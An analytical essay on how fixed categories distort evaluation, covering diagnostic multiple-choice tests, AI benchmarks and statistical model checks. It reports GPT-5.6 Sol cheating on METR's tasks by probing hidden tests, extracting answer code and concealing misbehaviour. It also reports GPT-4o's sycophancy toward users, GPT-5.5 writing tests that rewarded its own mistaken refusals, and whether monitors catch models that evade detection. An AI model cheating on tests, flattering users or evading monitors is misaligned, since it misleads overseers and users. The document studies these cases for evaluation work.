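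### Penalties for choosing a wrong answer

Mathematics questions largely avoid this doubt, because a number is clearly right or wrong. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), Kim and Jung used 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options. They removed the right answer and discarded questions where a remaining option might still be valid, such as the same number in another form. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and said that a right answer would earn 4 points, a wrong answer would lose 1, and abstaining would score 0.

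The nine models still chose an invalid answer in 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) to 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano) of cases. Kim and Jung then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly every time before the right answer was removed. GPT-5 chose an invalid answer in 10.2% of these and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. So even on problems they could reliably solve, both models sometimes picked a different number when their solution wasn't listed.

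Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made almost no difference. This is less surprising than it sounds, because all three penalties are mild. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering scores more on average than abstaining when

4p − (1 − p) > 0

which is true whenever p is above 20%. With a penalty of half a point the threshold is 11%, and with two points it is 33%. A model that cared only about its score should therefore answer even when it thinks it is probably wrong. To require 80% confidence, the penalty would have to be 16 points. The study therefore doesn't show how models behave when mistakes are really costly, as they often are in medicine.

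The instructions mattered more. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.0 Flash about the penalty but not that every option might be wrong, it chose an invalid answer on 31.2% of the questions it could reliably solve. Adding an explicit warning reduced this to 9.1%. Anyone who uses a language model to choose from a list of diagnoses can easily add a similar warning. It won't be enough by itself, since every model in the study still made some invalid choices after the warning.

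Language models may make more invalid choices outside mathematics. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini made an invalid choice 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% on mathematics questions. One likely reason is that a model can calculate a number and check whether it is listed, while a diagnosis seldom follows so exactly from a patient's symptoms. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, including the number of options.

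### Abstaining when the right answer is there

A model could answer every altered question correctly by always choosing "None of the other answers". Bedi and colleagues' study couldn't show how often a model would choose that option when one of the other answers was correct, because the original questions didn't include it. A better test would offer the option in both versions, so that a model that always chose it would score zero on the originals.

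Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested models that identify birds, cars and other things in photographs. They first added "None of the Above" alongside the right description, then removed that description, making "None of the Above" the correct answer. After the removal, accuracy was between 3% and 33.5%. The models also tended to choose longer options, even when these didn't match the picture. "None of the Above" is usually short, so some models may choose it less often for reasons unrelated to confidence.

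An extra option can also cause needless abstention. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three models logic questions whose answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

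Ling and colleagues then took the questions on which the models had abstained and asked them again without the extra option. The models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer but had declined to. However, guessing would get 50% right on a true-or-false question. If a model knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

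k + (1 − k)/2

and this equals 66% when k is 32%. So perhaps a third of the abstentions were needless, and the rest may have reflected real uncertainty.

Adding "Unknown" had little effect on questions with four options, including those in MedQA. The models chose it for 0.6% to 2.5% of the MedQA questions and lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. The risk of needless abstention is therefore probably greatest when a doctor asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

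The two teams also disagree about what causes the behaviour. Guo and colleagues suspect that models are reluctant to abstain because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people prefer helpful ones. They didn't test this by comparing models before and after the training. Ling and colleagues found that needless abstention appears when developers train a model to follow instructions, a stage that often includes such ratings. Both could be true if this training teaches a model to respond more to the form of a question than to what it knows.

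Models rarely abstained, and abstaining helped little, when Du and colleagues kept the right diagnosis on the list and added an "ABSTAIN" option. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 4.2% of questions and got 80.7% of the rest right, compared with 80.1% of all questions without the option. But it had got 80.9% of those remaining questions right without the option, so the small gain came from skipping harder questions. If anything, the option made its other answers slightly worse. Another model, Kev-4B, abstained on 24% of questions. It was also one of the two models whose accuracy rose in the answer-removal test, which may only mean that it is quick to reject any list.

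Results from the newest models show even more clearly why evaluators need to score both directions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight of these models on 194 questions about Arctic research, with the option "I abstain from answering" in both versions. The table gives results for five of them. The first two columns of figures are approximate because they are calculated from the abstention rates and a combined measure of accuracy.

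| Model | Answer listed: right | Answer listed: wrong | Answer listed: abstained | Answer removed: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions even when the right answer was among the options, and removing the answer raised that rate by only 11 percentage points, so the last column alone overstates how well it noticed a missing answer. The average difference across all eight models was 5 points. After correction for the number of tests, only Astra's and Fable 5.1's increases were statistically significant.

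Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake if the right answer was listed. This is harsh on Astra, which was right on about 92% of the questions it did answer, so it seems to have abstained mostly when it didn't know. It is more worrying that Astra chose a wrong answer on 26% of all questions after the researchers removed the right one, up from 3% before. If its responses changed only on the questions it had answered correctly, it chose a wrong answer on about two-thirds of those and abstained on only a third.

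A clinic would learn very little about its list from such a model's abstentions. Suppose that 4% of patients have an unlisted disease, as in the earlier coverage review example, and that the model abstains for 74% of them and 63% of everyone else. When it abstains, the chance that the patient's disease is unlisted rises only from 4% to 4.7%.

The Arctic results may not carry over to medicine. Language models wrote the questions from published papers, no expert checked them, and many concern details that few people would know. Nobody appears to have published a clinical version for these models yet, but the design would be easy to copy and more informative than another test that scores only the altered questions.

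### Letting the model write its own diagnosis

A model that writes its diagnosis in free text has no list to reject. It can name a disease that has no code in the hospital's system, or one that the person asking had not considered. This does remove one cause of missing categories, and removing the options seems to cost good models little accuracy. Bajwa and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro 162 medical questions with up to ten options, then gave them the same questions without options:

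| Model | With options | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 88.9% |

Neither drop was statistically significant, although DeepSeek R1's came close. The comparison is imperfect because the free-text prompt always asked for a diagnosis, even though a few of the questions were about statistics or treatment.

The scoring still depends on a fixed answer, because the evaluators accepted only each question's official answer or a clear synonym. Gemini 3 Pro got 18 of the free-text questions wrong by this standard, but clinicians on the research team judged 17 of those answers medically reasonable, in some cases because they reflected newer guidelines. If all 17 deserve credit, the model's accuracy was 99.4% instead of 88.9%.

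The higher figure is probably an overestimate. A single clinician assessed each free-text answer, and a fluent argument for a diagnosis may make a reviewer too ready to accept it. But the gap between the two figures is more than five times the difference between Gemini's scores with and without options, so the scoring method matters more than the question format for a model this good.

The answer key can also leave out the true disease. If an evaluator takes her reference labels from the health centre that recorded lung cancer as asthma, she will mark a model wrong for writing "possible lung cancer". Letting the model write freely doesn't correct the labels. She would need a clinician who doesn't know which answers came from the model to review those that differ from the key, along with a sample of those that match. The clinician should also decide which differently worded names mean the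 same disease, since the test of NSIDDx showed how much the matching method can change the score.

### Making a list before the tests are done

A model that can name any disease may still fail to consider the right one early enough. Doctors usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and use it to decide which tests to order. If the list omits the true cause, they may never order the test that would reveal it.

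*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a 2026 press release from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes a study of this stage. Researchers gave 21 language models 29 published cases, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms and then adding examination findings and test results. Medical students assessed the answers. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

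These figures measure different abilities. By the end of a published case, somebody has already ordered the decisive test, and the model only has to recognise what the result means. When the models' early lists were inadequate, the researchers gave them the next results anyway. In a real clinic, a poor early list could mean nobody orders those tests. The Ugandan patients doctors treated for tuberculosis before finding lung cancer show how long this can delay a diagnosis.

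A differential can be inadequate because it leaves out a dangerous alternative or includes something implausible, as well as because it misses the true disease, so the 80% isn't the share of cases in which the models overlooked the true disease. The figure also depends on how strictly the lists were marked, since two good doctors often write different ones. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Grok 4, and newer ones generally did better, so current models may have improved further.

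A free-text system can also create a closed list. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that normally writes four possible diagnoses, compares the evidence for each and then selects one. It can report that the evidence is insufficient, but it cannot add another diagnosis at the last step. If the true disease isn't on the list, the final comparison has the same weakness as a multiple-choice question without the right answer.

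An evaluator can adapt the answer-removal test to free text by withholding information instead of removing an option. She could find patients whose later scans showed lung cancer, give the model only what the health centre recorded at the first visit, and check whether it mentions cancer or asks for a scan. She would also need to include patients with the same symptoms who had asthma, because a model that suggested cancer for every cough would otherwise pass.

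## Missing categories in the evaluation of AI systems

People who evaluate AI systems also sort results into categories fixed in advance. They score a test run as a success or a failure, check a new model for known faults from a list, or pick the cause of an error from a set of options. If a system does something these categories don't cover, evaluators either put it in the closest category or never look for it.

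### When a test run is neither a success nor a failure

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a person, and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

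The calculation needs every run to count as a success or a failure, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

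| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Even the model's rank is unclear. METR had earlier estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears weaker than that model if cheating counts as failure and far stronger if it counts as success.

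A made-up example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 of 70) if the evaluator leaves out the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Now suppose the model cheats equally often at every task length, and its success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the length doubles. Its horizon is then four hours if cheating counts as failure and 32 hours if it counts as success.

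Each rule for scoring runs with cheating assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that it would have solved them as often as the others, which is doubtful because a model may well cheat more on tasks it can't solve. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

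METR could recognise and name the cheating, so the category is missing from the score but not from METR's records. The right way to score cheating depends on the question. A company that wants honest work on an eight-hour job should count it as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating can't find out from runs in which it cheated. Publishing the shares of runs in which the model succeeded, failed and cheated would let both use the figure they need. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success, however METR scored the cheating it did detect.

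METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. A nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also finds it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It argues that the monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too, such as systematic power-seeking. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the misbehaviour people notice is likely to be the easiest to notice. METR recognises part of this problem when it says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

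### A fault that no launch test measured

Tests sometimes leave out a fault altogether. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

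OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the release. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

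None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The only warning before the release came from expert testers, who talked to the model without a fixed list of faults to check. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and now calls that decision wrong.

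The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings to compare versions. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the ratings will produce more flattery, and the more flattering version will score higher in the test. An evaluator who takes her reference labels from the health centre's records has the same problem.

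After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it would let volunteers try some models before their general release.

The sycophancy tests cover only a fault that OpenAI now knows about. Letting testers' judgement block a release is more likely to catch the next unexpected fault, because testers can describe a problem that nobody has named. However, it is unclear how often this rule would block harmless updates, since OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. The company could find out by saving testers' comments before every release and comparing them with what users later report.

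### Choosing the cause of a failure from a list

After a test reveals a failure, evaluators often choose its cause from a fixed list. Three studies take different approaches to failures that fit none of the listed causes. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require tools such as search engines and databases. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for businesses. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) had experts look for errors in automated explanations of a language model's internal features.

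| Study | What gets a diagnosis | Categories | If no category fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandi and colleagues | Runs that score below 0.75 | 11 causes | The diagnosing model must still choose one |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Working agents that score poorly | 6 causes, including "other design flaws" | Reviewers may choose "other" only for a specific flaw |
| Kim and colleagues | All 16,384 features | 5 categories | Every feature still ends up in one |

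In *MCP-Atlas*, each task has a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, and an answer's score is roughly the share of those facts it gets right. For each run that scores below 0.75, a language model chooses the main cause of failure, such as using the wrong tool or stopping too early. The model attributed 63.3% of about 6,900 failures to poor reasoning and the rest to poor use of tools.

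All 11 causes are faults in the tested model. But Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that a few failures come from their limit of 100 tool calls per task, and that changes in live online services or errors in the lists of facts can also lower scores. The diagnosing model has to attribute these failures to the tested model too. They are probably a small share of the total, but readers can't work out the share from the published percentages.

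Forcing a choice also makes differences between models hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 come from three different developers, yet each stopped too early in just under 4% of its failures, while every other model did so in at least 11%. All three also had higher shares of logical errors than any other model. Bandi and colleagues suggest that the newest models keep working to the end of a task but then misuse what they have found. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the diagnosing model had applied the list differently to those three models. Relabelling a sample by hand would help show which explanation is correct.

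The 0.75 threshold hides errors in answers that pass. GPT-5.5 scored at least 0.75 on 75.3% of tasks but at least 0.90 on only 56.4%. So on about 19% of tasks, it passed despite missing at least part of a required fact, and nobody diagnosed these errors.

*AppSci-Bench* makes better use of a residual category. Reviewers can choose "other design flaws" only if they have found a specific flaw that the five named causes don't cover. If they are just uncertain, they leave the cause unresolved. This distinguishes a missing category from insufficient evidence, as "other" and "unspecified" do in medical codes.

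Uncertain cases can be left out of the totals. Srivastava and colleagues report analysing 287 attempts to build an agent. Their table lists 28 that produced no agent, 87 whose agent did not work properly, 75 whose agent scored poorly and 78 whose agent did well enough, which adds up to 268. The other 19 may have had too little evidence to classify, but the table has no row for them.

The same study handles missing evidence better when it tests how models respond to a difficult customer, such as one who tells them to skip testing. The researchers planned 40 instances of this kind of pressure. Nine never came up and seven came up too late for the model to respond, so they treated all 16 as uninformative. The models resisted 12 of the remaining 24, or 50%. Counting the 16 as passes would have raised the figure to 28 of 40, or 70%.

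Even a carefully defined "other" category can be too narrow. In this study it means a flaw in the agent, so it can't record a flaw in the test. In a separate check of three of their tests, the researchers had a language model judge whether each reference label followed from the rules available to the builder. The label did in 59 of 60 cases for an invoice-review task, but in only 28 of 50 for a task on finding policy violations in documents. The judge may have been wrong about some of the other 22. But if the answer key is wrong, an agent could get a low score for following the rules correctly, and every cause on the list would still be a flaw in the agent.

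A system can also write tests that repeat its own mistake. GPT-5.5 was building a customer service agent for a bank and wrongly assumed that the agent could not look up customers by email, so it wrote a test that rewarded the agent for refusing those lookups. The agent eventually got a perfect score on GPT-5.5's tests, but in one external trial it succeeded in only 5 of 97 scenarios. The refusals don't explain all of those failures, but the internal tests could not have revealed the mistake because they marked the refusals as correct.

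*DECODE* applies a fixed list of categories to explanations of how a model works. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept, such as mathematics or misspelled words. Other language models read text that activates a feature and write an explanation of what the feature responds to.

Three experts each sorted the features into five categories: the explanation is right, it misses a pattern in the wording, it misses a pattern in the context, two features divide one concept arbitrarily, or the feature follows no coherent pattern, which Kim and colleagues call noisy activation. Each expert gave a final label to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. The experts could mark a feature as "unsure", but every feature had to end up in one of the five categories.

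Between 43% and 46% of the features fell under "noisy activation". Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the autoencoder, and that retraining it would fix them while better instructions for the explaining models would not. But they also say their list may be missing two categories, one for features that respond to several unrelated concepts and one for features best understood by what they make the model write. In the second case, the feature may be sound and the experts may have looked at the wrong evidence, so retraining the autoencoder could be a waste of effort.

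All three experts found noisy activation to be the most common failure, but they chose from the same five categories. Kim and colleagues also scored the experts against reference labels for 233 features, which one of the researchers had produced with help from a language model. Those labels use the same five categories, so neither the experts' agreement nor their scores could reveal a sixth.

The experts found errors that automated scores missed. Rules based only on the scores put 58% of the noisy features in the reference set under "well-explained", while the experts' sessions correctly identified 67% to 87% of them. Because so few labels were extended to 16,384 features, the classifier may also be confidently wrong about features unlike any the experts looked at, and Kim and colleagues warn that their checks may not detect this. Such features might belong in one of the existing categories,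 so adding a category would not solve the problem.

### Matching an AI system's concepts to human ones

The experts using *DECODE* had to decide what each feature meant in human terms. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call the general problem ontology identification. The problem is to find which parts of a learned model's internal representation correspond to the concepts people use. The match may not be simple. For example, a description of a room that lists the position of every atom contains all the information about the chairs, but it has no entry called "chair".

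A common example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system learns to predict what its cameras will record. A second program, the reporter, reads the system's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter on cases they understand, such as clear footage of an untouched vault. But they also need it to answer correctly when they don't know what happened, such as after a theft by a method nobody has imagined.

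At least two different reporters would fit the training labels. One's output depends on whether the diamond is there, and the other's depends on whether a person watching the footage would think it is there. Their outputs match on every case that people have labelled correctly, but differ if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. More labels from clear footage won't distinguish the two reporters, just as more records can't distinguish two patient populations that look identical in a clinic's data. Choosing the simpler reporter may not help either, because translating a huge, unfamiliar model into human concepts could take a more complicated program than imitating a person's guess.

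Some people object that this reasoning proves too much, because programs learn to tell cats from dogs even though any set of labelled pictures fits many different rules. People also learn one another's concepts from a few examples and can often tell when someone has understood. These examples show that learning from limited data is possible, but not that anyone can guarantee the result. A classifier can be useful if it gets most ordinary pictures right, whereas the reporter has to be right in unusual cases, when someone may be trying to steal the diamond.

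A more ambitious argument tries to show that no method could guarantee a safe match. It assumes that such a method exists and draws out the consequences:

1. From a limited set of labelled cases, the method produces a reporter that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no".
2. The reporter also says "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the labelled set. Without this condition, a reporter that refused to answer every new case would qualify.
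3. Because the new "yes" must be correct, people can add that case to the labelled set and run the method again.
4. By repeating this, they could extend the concept to cases that no human understands, without providing any more labels.
5. In some of those cases, the right answer depends on what people care about, and the original labels don't contain that information. So no such method can exist.

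Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs look healthy, but it starves because its body can no longer use ordinary food. The same operation would not harm a diamond. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could label many examples of healthy dogs without including any that would teach the reporter that this operation harms dogs.

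The fourth step has a gap, because a method can keep improving without improving much. For example, a program that classifies short texts could learn in each round to ignore one more trailing space. It would handle new texts after every round but never learn to classify a difficult one. The argument could instead assume that the method solves a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round, but it would then rule out only methods that meet this much stronger condition.

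A deeper objection is that repetition cannot create information. Each new label follows from the earlier labels and the method's assumptions, so anything the reporter eventually learns must have been implicit at the start. Defenders of the argument accept this but say that nobody knows how much information the original examples contain. If they contain enough, the rounds are only steps in one long calculation, and there is no contradiction. The argument therefore depends on the claim in the fifth step that the information is missing. That claim is plausible, but its defenders concede that they have no formal proof of it.

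Real reporters would also give high probabilities instead of certainty. If each new label has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 new labels are all right is only 37%. Requiring two reporters to agree could reduce the risk. If each is independently wrong in 1% of cases, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. But reporters trained on the same examples are likely to make the same mistakes. Giving them different sensors may help, though a single trick could still fool both.

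Perhaps the reporter could reply "unclear" in strange cases, and the AI system could choose only plans that leave the diamond unmistakably in the vault. This would avoid many difficult judgements, provided that the reporter could recognise strange cases. The mirror-image dog would pass an ordinary health check, so the reporter would have to know that mirroring is dangerous for a dog but harmless for a diamond. Otherwise, someone would have to think to ask whether the dog could still eat.

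## Deciding whether the data, the model or the categories are at fault

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic classifier on 2,000 patients, and its answer matches the recorded diagnosis for 1,900 of them, or 95%. Of the 100 errors, 40 are in a group of 100 patients with a cough and weight loss. The classifier therefore matches the recorded diagnosis for 60% of this group and 96.8% of everyone else. Retraining it from different random starting points doesn't help, and the gap appears again in new patients, so it isn't a false alarm from searching many clusters.

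At least five faults could produce this structured residual. To tell them apart, the hospital needs observations that would turn out differently depending on which fault is present:

| Possible fault | What to do | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Experts relabel the group from the same list, without seeing the old labels or the classifier's answers | Many of the 40 "errors" were correct answers |
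| Weak model | Try other algorithms and more training data | Another model does well with the same inputs and labels |
| Changed population | Test the classifier on similar patients from the time and place of its training data | It does well on them and badly only on the recent patients |
| Unmeasured variable | Measure the variable in a sample of the group and retrain | The classifier now finds the right listed diagnosis |
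| Missing or merged category | Experts with fuller information diagnose the group in their own words | Many diagnoses are not on the list, or one label covers patients who need different treatments |

The hospital should check the labels before it retrains the classifier. If one ward always records asthma in these patients as pneumonia, adding more of its records will only train the classifier to repeat the ward's mistake and make the measured errors disappear. Relabelling only 100 patients also takes fairly little work.

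Two faults can also hide each other. A health centre that buys a scanner but leaves "lung cancer" off its list will still record the tumours under another name. If it adds the label without buying a scanner, staff will seldom have grounds to use the label. An evaluator who tried each change separately might see no improvement and wrongly rule out both faults.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

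Statisticians have a general method for finding where a model fails to describe the data. They need it because, as the psychologist John Kruschke points out, Bayesian inference shows only which of the available parameter values are less bad than the others, and even the best of them may fit poorly.

The method is called a posterior predictive check. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe it as imagining that someone repeats today's experiment tomorrow, with the same model and the same unknown parameter values. It has four steps:

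1. Fit the model to the real data, y.
2. Draw a plausible set of parameter values, given y, and use them to simulate a new dataset of the same size, y_rep.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose a feature of the data, T, such as the average or the largest value, and see where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

The result is often given as a p-value:

p = P[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y]

A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect.

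The earlier register of 100 "asthma" patients included 90 with narrowed airways and ten with tumours. If each patient uses an inhaler during five attacks, and it relieves 80% of attacks in the first group and none in the second, it relieves 360 of the 500 attacks, or 72%. A model with a single category gives every attack a 72% chance of relief. Its simulated registers will average 360 relieved attacks, so the model passes a check on the average.

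Now let T be the number of patients who get no relief in any of their five attacks. Under the model, each patient has a 0.28⁵ chance of this, or about 0.0017. About 84% of simulated registers would contain no such patient and 14% would contain one. The real register contains ten, which the model would produce less than once in a trillion registers. *Posterior p values*, from the documentation of the statistics program Stan, shows a similar contrast. A model of the wrong type reproduced the average of some count data well (p = 0.49), but none of its simulated datasets varied as much as the real one.

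Suppose the hospital runs this kind of check on its classifier, which gave its answers for the 100 patients in the failing group an average probability of 90%. Diagnoses simulated from its probabilities would contradict its answers about 10 times, with a standard deviation of at most 3. The hospital counted 40 errors, so the probabilities are badly wrong for this group. If the average probability had been 60%, 40 errors would match the expected number. These patients would be hard to diagnose from the recorded inputs, but the check would not help determine whether a measurement or a category was missing.

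A failed check also leaves open whether the data, the model or the categories are at fault. The ten patients without relief might have tumours, they might be holding the inhaler wrongly, or a clerk might have entered "no relief" wherever the form was blank. Gelman and colleagues give a real example, a brain scan that sorted about 6 million gamma-ray detections into 22,464 bins. They measured the misfit between the observed counts and the best-fitting image with a χ² statistic. Random variation should have kept the statistic below about 23,000, but it was about 30,000. The possible causes they list include an error in the assumed link between the image and the detectors, counts that vary more than the model allows, and the division of a continuous image into pixels.

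The same ambiguity affects models that rely on a simulator, a program that generates artificial data from chosen parameter values. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) says that a failed check could mean that the parameter estimates are inaccurate or that the simulator cannot produce the observed data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) adds that the estimates may be poor because there was too little training data. A research team could try adding training data first, since that is usually easier than rewriting the simulator.

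Passing a check is weaker evidence still, because the result depends on which feature the analyst chose. The standard check also uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Dutta and Moran (2026) explain in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* that this makes its p-values uncalibrated, meaning that a correct model would not produce values below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. Comparing the simulations with data held out from the fitting generally corrects this. Andrew Gelman argues in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that the p-value is simply the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the observed data, and needs no correction, but Greenland was not persuaded. A hospital with enough patients can avoid the dispute by holding out some of their data.

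Even a check on held-out data can miss merged groups. Dutta and Moran generated data from two clusters, containing 70% and 30% of the cases, and fitted a model that assumes a single bell-shaped group. New data simulated from that assumption failed the check. But when they simulated from the pattern of cases the model had inferred from the data, as many modern image generators do, the simulated data passed. The check compared only the overall average, which was realistic even though the single-group assumption was false. An evaluator looking for a merged category should therefore simulate from the model's original assumptions and compare features that the presence of two groups would affect.

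### A procedure that can end without a verdict

Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, propose a procedure for the whole diagnosis, from the first odd result to a decisive test. They call it VER, a French abbreviation for explanatory and representational vigilance. They published it in June 2026 and revised it heavily in September. A representation, in their sense, is whatever a system uses to organise its observations for a task, including variables, rules and the features a network has learned. This is close to a measurement ontology, but broader. The current version has seven stages:

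1. Trace: record what was observed and where it came from.
2. Evidence: state which claims each observation supports, which it contradicts and which it cannot decide.
3. Insufficiency: ask whether the current representation accounts for the observations. "No major insufficiency" is an allowed answer.
4. Regime hypotheses: list every explanation that still fits.
5. Transition assessment: if results have changed over time, decide whether this is ordinary variation, gradual drift, adaptation or a deeper change.
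6. Vigilance: look for faults in the analysis itself, such as a new instrument, a new software version, missing data or a circular test.
7. Probe: choose an observation for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

The analyst then adds the probe's result as a new trace and repeats the procedure. Collecting more data is a poor probe if all the explanations predict that the new data will look like the old. If a probe doesn't distinguish between the explanations, the analyst must record that and not count the result as support for one of them.

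The analyst can also reach the verdict "non-determined" when the available evidence fits two or more explanations equally well. This verdict is useful because, as *MCP-Atlas* showed, an evaluator who has to choose one cause for every failure will produce tidy percentages that include guesses.

Raynal and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two thought experiments. In one, a classifier is 95% accurate but keeps failing in a small subgroup, even after some retraining. They consider four possible causes, which are noisy labels, a shift in the population, an omitted variable and a representation that has lost distinctions needed to classify the subgroup. To test these, they would verify the labels independently, measure the omitted variable and compare the current representation with a richer one on held-out cases from the subgroup. If the errors persist after the first two checks and only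 the richer representation removes them, the representation is probably at fault.

In the other case, a model's error rate rises gradually after someone replaces a sensor. The errors are patterned and persistent, so an analyst might conclude that the representation no longer fits. Recalibration then shows that the new sensor's readings are all shifted by a fixed amount. Correcting the shift restores the original pattern of errors, so the representation doesn't need to change. The gradual rise is a little odd, because a fixed shift would normally raise the error rate at once unless the sensors were replaced one at a time. It would be sensible to check the instruments much earlier than the sixth stage, since this often takes only an afternoon.

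VER includes a further test for models that seem to need a patient's history. Suppose a model predicts readmissions better when its inputs include each patient's number of past admissions. Past admissions may matter in themselves, or they may stand in for something about the patient's present condition that the clinic hasn't measured. The clinic could measure lung function today and add it to the model. If past admissions then stop improving the predictions, the model had been missing information about the patient's present condition.

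Raynal and colleagues have not tested VER, and they say plainly that they claim no empirical validation. They propose a blinded benchmark with six kinds of case, in which somebody has established the right answer independently:

| Case | Right response |
|---|---|
| The representation is sufficient | Report no major insufficiency |
| The data are inadequate or corrupted | Identify this before blaming the representation |
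| The representation is insufficient | Detect the failure and propose a discriminating probe |
| The evidence fits several explanations | Answer "non-determined" until a discriminating test is available |
| History seems to matter, but a fuller description of the present explains the effect | Avoid claiming that history matters in itself |
| History still matters after that | Keep the explanation and propose a test of it |

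Each case would go through ordinary reasoning, standard diagnostic tools and VER, with human experts as a further comparison where possible. Some cases would contain traps, such as a persuasive but unsupported story, a prestigious name or text that imitates VER's vocabulary without its logic. Results would be reported separately for each kind of case, because a system that always answered "non-determined" would do perfectly on one kind and badly on the others.

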